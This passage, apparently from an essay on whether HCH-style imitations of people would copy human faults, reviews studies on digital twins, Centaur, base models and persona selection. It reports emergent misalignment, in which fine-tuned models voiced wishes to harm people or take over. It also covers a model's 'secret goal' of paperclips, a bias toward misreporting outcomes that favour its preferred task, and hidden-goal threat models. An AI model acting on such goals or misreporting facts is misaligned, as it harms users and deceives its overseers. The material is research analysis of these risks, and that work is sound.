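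Peng and colleagues scored each twin by how close its answer came to the person's. If the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that knew only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, so on a typical question the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

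The two studies differ partly because Park and colleagues asked about settled attitudes. The interview contains the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about things the twins had never encountered, which is closer to what HCH would require. However, their study used earlier models and relied on prompts, whereas HCH would train a model on a person's recorded work.

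The results are weak mainly because the twins copied the participants poorly, not because the participants did anything wrong. This supports critics who doubt that a prompt can turn a language model into a faithful copy of a person.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can describe a group accurately without reliably matching the individuals in it. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question. A model that says yes for a random 60% of them reproduces the group's split exactly, but it matches individual answers only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on average. Saying yes for everyone would match 60% of them.

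Models can simulate the answers of groups quite well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys of kinds it had seen in training, about 6% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. That accuracy may be enough for a pollster, but HCH needs copies that act like a particular person from one question to the next.

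Even group results can hide a problem for HCH. When Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts, its simulated answers varied 70% as much as the participants' real answers. Adding the interview and survey raised this to 87%. The simulations also tied people's attitudes too closely to their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, but 0.57 in simulations from demographic facts alone and 0.38 in those that also used the interview and survey.

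A mixed pool of such copies could therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes than the people they imitate. The people clearly aren't the cause, but we can't tell from these results how much is due to poor copying and how much to post-training, because Opus 5.5 has already been post-trained as an assistant.

### Predicting a choice and acting alone

Centaur is a cleaner test because its developers fine-tuned it only to reproduce people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on a dataset of 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

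For these new people, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for each task. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also did better than both on a familiar task whose story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

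In these tests, Centaur saw everything the person had done so far and predicted only the next choice, whereas a copy in HCH has to continue from its own earlier output. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the difference with a program that usually repeats the last choice. It predicts a person quite well in a game where people seldom switch, but it may never switch when it plays alone.

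Centaur played a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the machines swapped payout rates. People change their choice within several rounds of the swap. Centaur, playing alone, adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the machine that now paid out less often. The original Llama was worse at prediction but switched in a more human way. Fixed weights therefore can't fully explain Centaur's failure, since Llama's weights were fixed too.

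The two teams disagree about another game, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone and found that it scored about as well as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left.

Centaur may also be predicting people's choices for the wrong reasons. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks that Centaur fits best, with the instructions deleted or replaced by an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. It did better still with the real instructions, so they had some effect. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage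 to patterns in people's earlier choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. This is the same worry about matching behaviour as in the example of the simulated fly with a worm's neurons.

The people in the slot-machine game adapted and Centaur often didn't, so it copied them poorly. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that a good prediction score doesn't show how a copy will behave. But the failure was harmless, because a copy that keeps pulling a losing lever is useless rather than hostile. Christiano hopes inexact copies will fail in this way.

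### Human habits in base models

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with the assistants that the same developers had made from them through post-training. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model's predictions tracked people's decisions more closely in 213 of 235 comparisons. Base models still won about five times as often as assistants when both received identical text, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

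The assistants did better on games with a single round, winning 57 of 71 comparisons. They also did better in the first round of longer games. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on, when people were responding to how the other player had treated them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes a model towards behaviour that people approve of and away from what people actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating.

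Here the base models seem to have copied people fairly well, including their faults. In HCH a prediction is also an action, so a faithful copy would sometimes retaliate against a colleague who had let it down. This gives Dai's side some support, although retaliating in a bargaining game is very different from abusing great power. Developers who make a copy nicer may also make it less faithful. Shapira and colleagues could test only open models, and most of their participants didn't know they were playing against language models.

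Errors of reasoning are harder to trace to people. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The team fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which produced 12 models.

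The models' biases were more similar when they shared a base model than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases did not come from the instruction data. On a measure of how well each model fits its group, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but only the one for base model was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

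The details don't fit the idea that the models inherited these biases from human writers. On three biases that Itzhak and colleagues examined closely, the base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the strongest human-like bias. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 on one of them, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgements of logic, and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction from people's.

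Pretraining seems to leave a tendency that fine-tuning then brings out, and the tendency need not be a human one. The two base models also differ in design, not just in training data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a copy keeps traces of its base model, though it only weakly supports the claim that those traces came from the people who wrote the training data.

### One character among many

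Human writing contains many characters that no sensible person would choose to copy. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) describe the view that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate whatever produced the text, including agents with any kind of goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic develop this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a model learns during pretraining to play a vast range of real and fictional characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

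Some of their evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason why post-training would encourage such claims, but they are natural for a character that the model has built from human ones.

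In a more worrying example, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, up to a mention of its "secret goal". The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the standard goal of a dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and no human author wanted a world full of paperclips either. The model was continuing a familiar plot about AI, as in Gwern Branwen's short story. For HCH this counts as bad copying, because the model is imitating the wrong character.

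Developers can influence which characters are available. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI behaviour to a model's pretraining text. The resulting assistant behaved worse when the descriptions were of bad behaviour and better when they were of good behaviour.

Post-training can also have effects beyond the character it is meant to shape. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the model's task, either a probability puzzle (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task. Its base model typically gave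 each side about 50%.

This is the clearest case of a trait that came from later training, because the base model didn't have it. The preference is benign, but it distorted a prediction about something the Assistant doesn't control. A copy with this fault might misreport facts that would lead to work it dislikes.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the chosen character explains. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral simulation, and all the goals belong to its characters. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. This second picture is close to the fear of inner optimisers. Assistants usually continue ordinary text much as base models do, with no sign of a consistent hidden aim, and Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the second picture. They add that this could change with much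 more post-training.

If they are right, Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators rarely develop their own goals looks stronger, and the main danger for HCH is that training selects the wrong character.

### Bad examples in one narrow task

Fine-tuning can select the wrong character by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic and harmful replies to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the flawed code as teaching material.

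Those controls show that learning to write flawed code wasn't enough to produce the effect. It depended on what kind of person would write such code in that situation. Marks and colleagues explain the effect by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful. A malicious Assistant would slip a flaw into its code half the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds by 50, so after two examples they favour the malicious character by 2.5 to 1. If the user asked for a flaw, both characters would supply one, so the odds wouldn't change.

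Real fine-tuning isn't this tidy, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the idea is too strong. But they also describe other evidence for the idea. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The pattern is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

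Human writing contributed to this fault by supplying the villains, and fine-tuning on bad examples contributed by selecting one. The fine-tuning was imitation learning, with no rewards, so training a model on recordings of a real person's work could in principle cause the same problem. For example, if a decent programmer often left security holes through carelessness, a model trained on the recordings might learn to imitate someone who leaves them on purpose.

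That would support Yudkowsky's argument that a rough copy may differ from the original in more dangerous ways than being slightly less intelligent. The experiments don't show that ordinary mistakes are enough to cause broad misalignment, because the training examples were far worse than a competent person's work. The remedy, called inoculation prompting, also looks easy to apply. When researchers change the prompts to ask openly for insecure code, the same flawed answers no longer make the model broadly misaligned.

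### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these experiments fully shows whether a model's bad behaviour comes from the people it imitates or from imitating them inaccurately, because nobody can test the millions of people who wrote the pretraining text. A better experiment would start with a few hundred people whose behaviour researchers can measure. The researchers would record these people's ordinary work and also give them tempting situations, such as a code review in which admitting a mistake costs them a bonus. Two weeks later, as in the study by Park and colleagues, they would put everyone in similar situations again to measure how consistent each person is.

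The researchers would then pretrain two models of the same design, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without stories about villains and rogue AI. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one design on different texts but judged it too costly. Using small models would make it affordable, though the results might not hold for large ones. After that, the researchers would fine-tune both models on the people's recorded work alone, test them, train them further by reward, and test them again. They would repeat each step with several random seeds and let the models act on their own earlier choices, as copies in HCH would.

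Suppose the people hide a mistake 4% of the time, copies trained only on their work do so 9% of the time, and the same copies do so 15% of the time after training by reward. Then 4 percentage points come from the people, 5 from bad copying and 6 from the rewards. If the copies that never read about villains hide mistakes only 5% of the time before any rewards, most of the bad copying came from characters in the pretraining text. The researchers would need about 380 independent answers from the people and 380 from the copies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 9%.

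They could then let the people consult the copies and train a second generation on the results, to see whether the people catch the copies' errors or pass them on.
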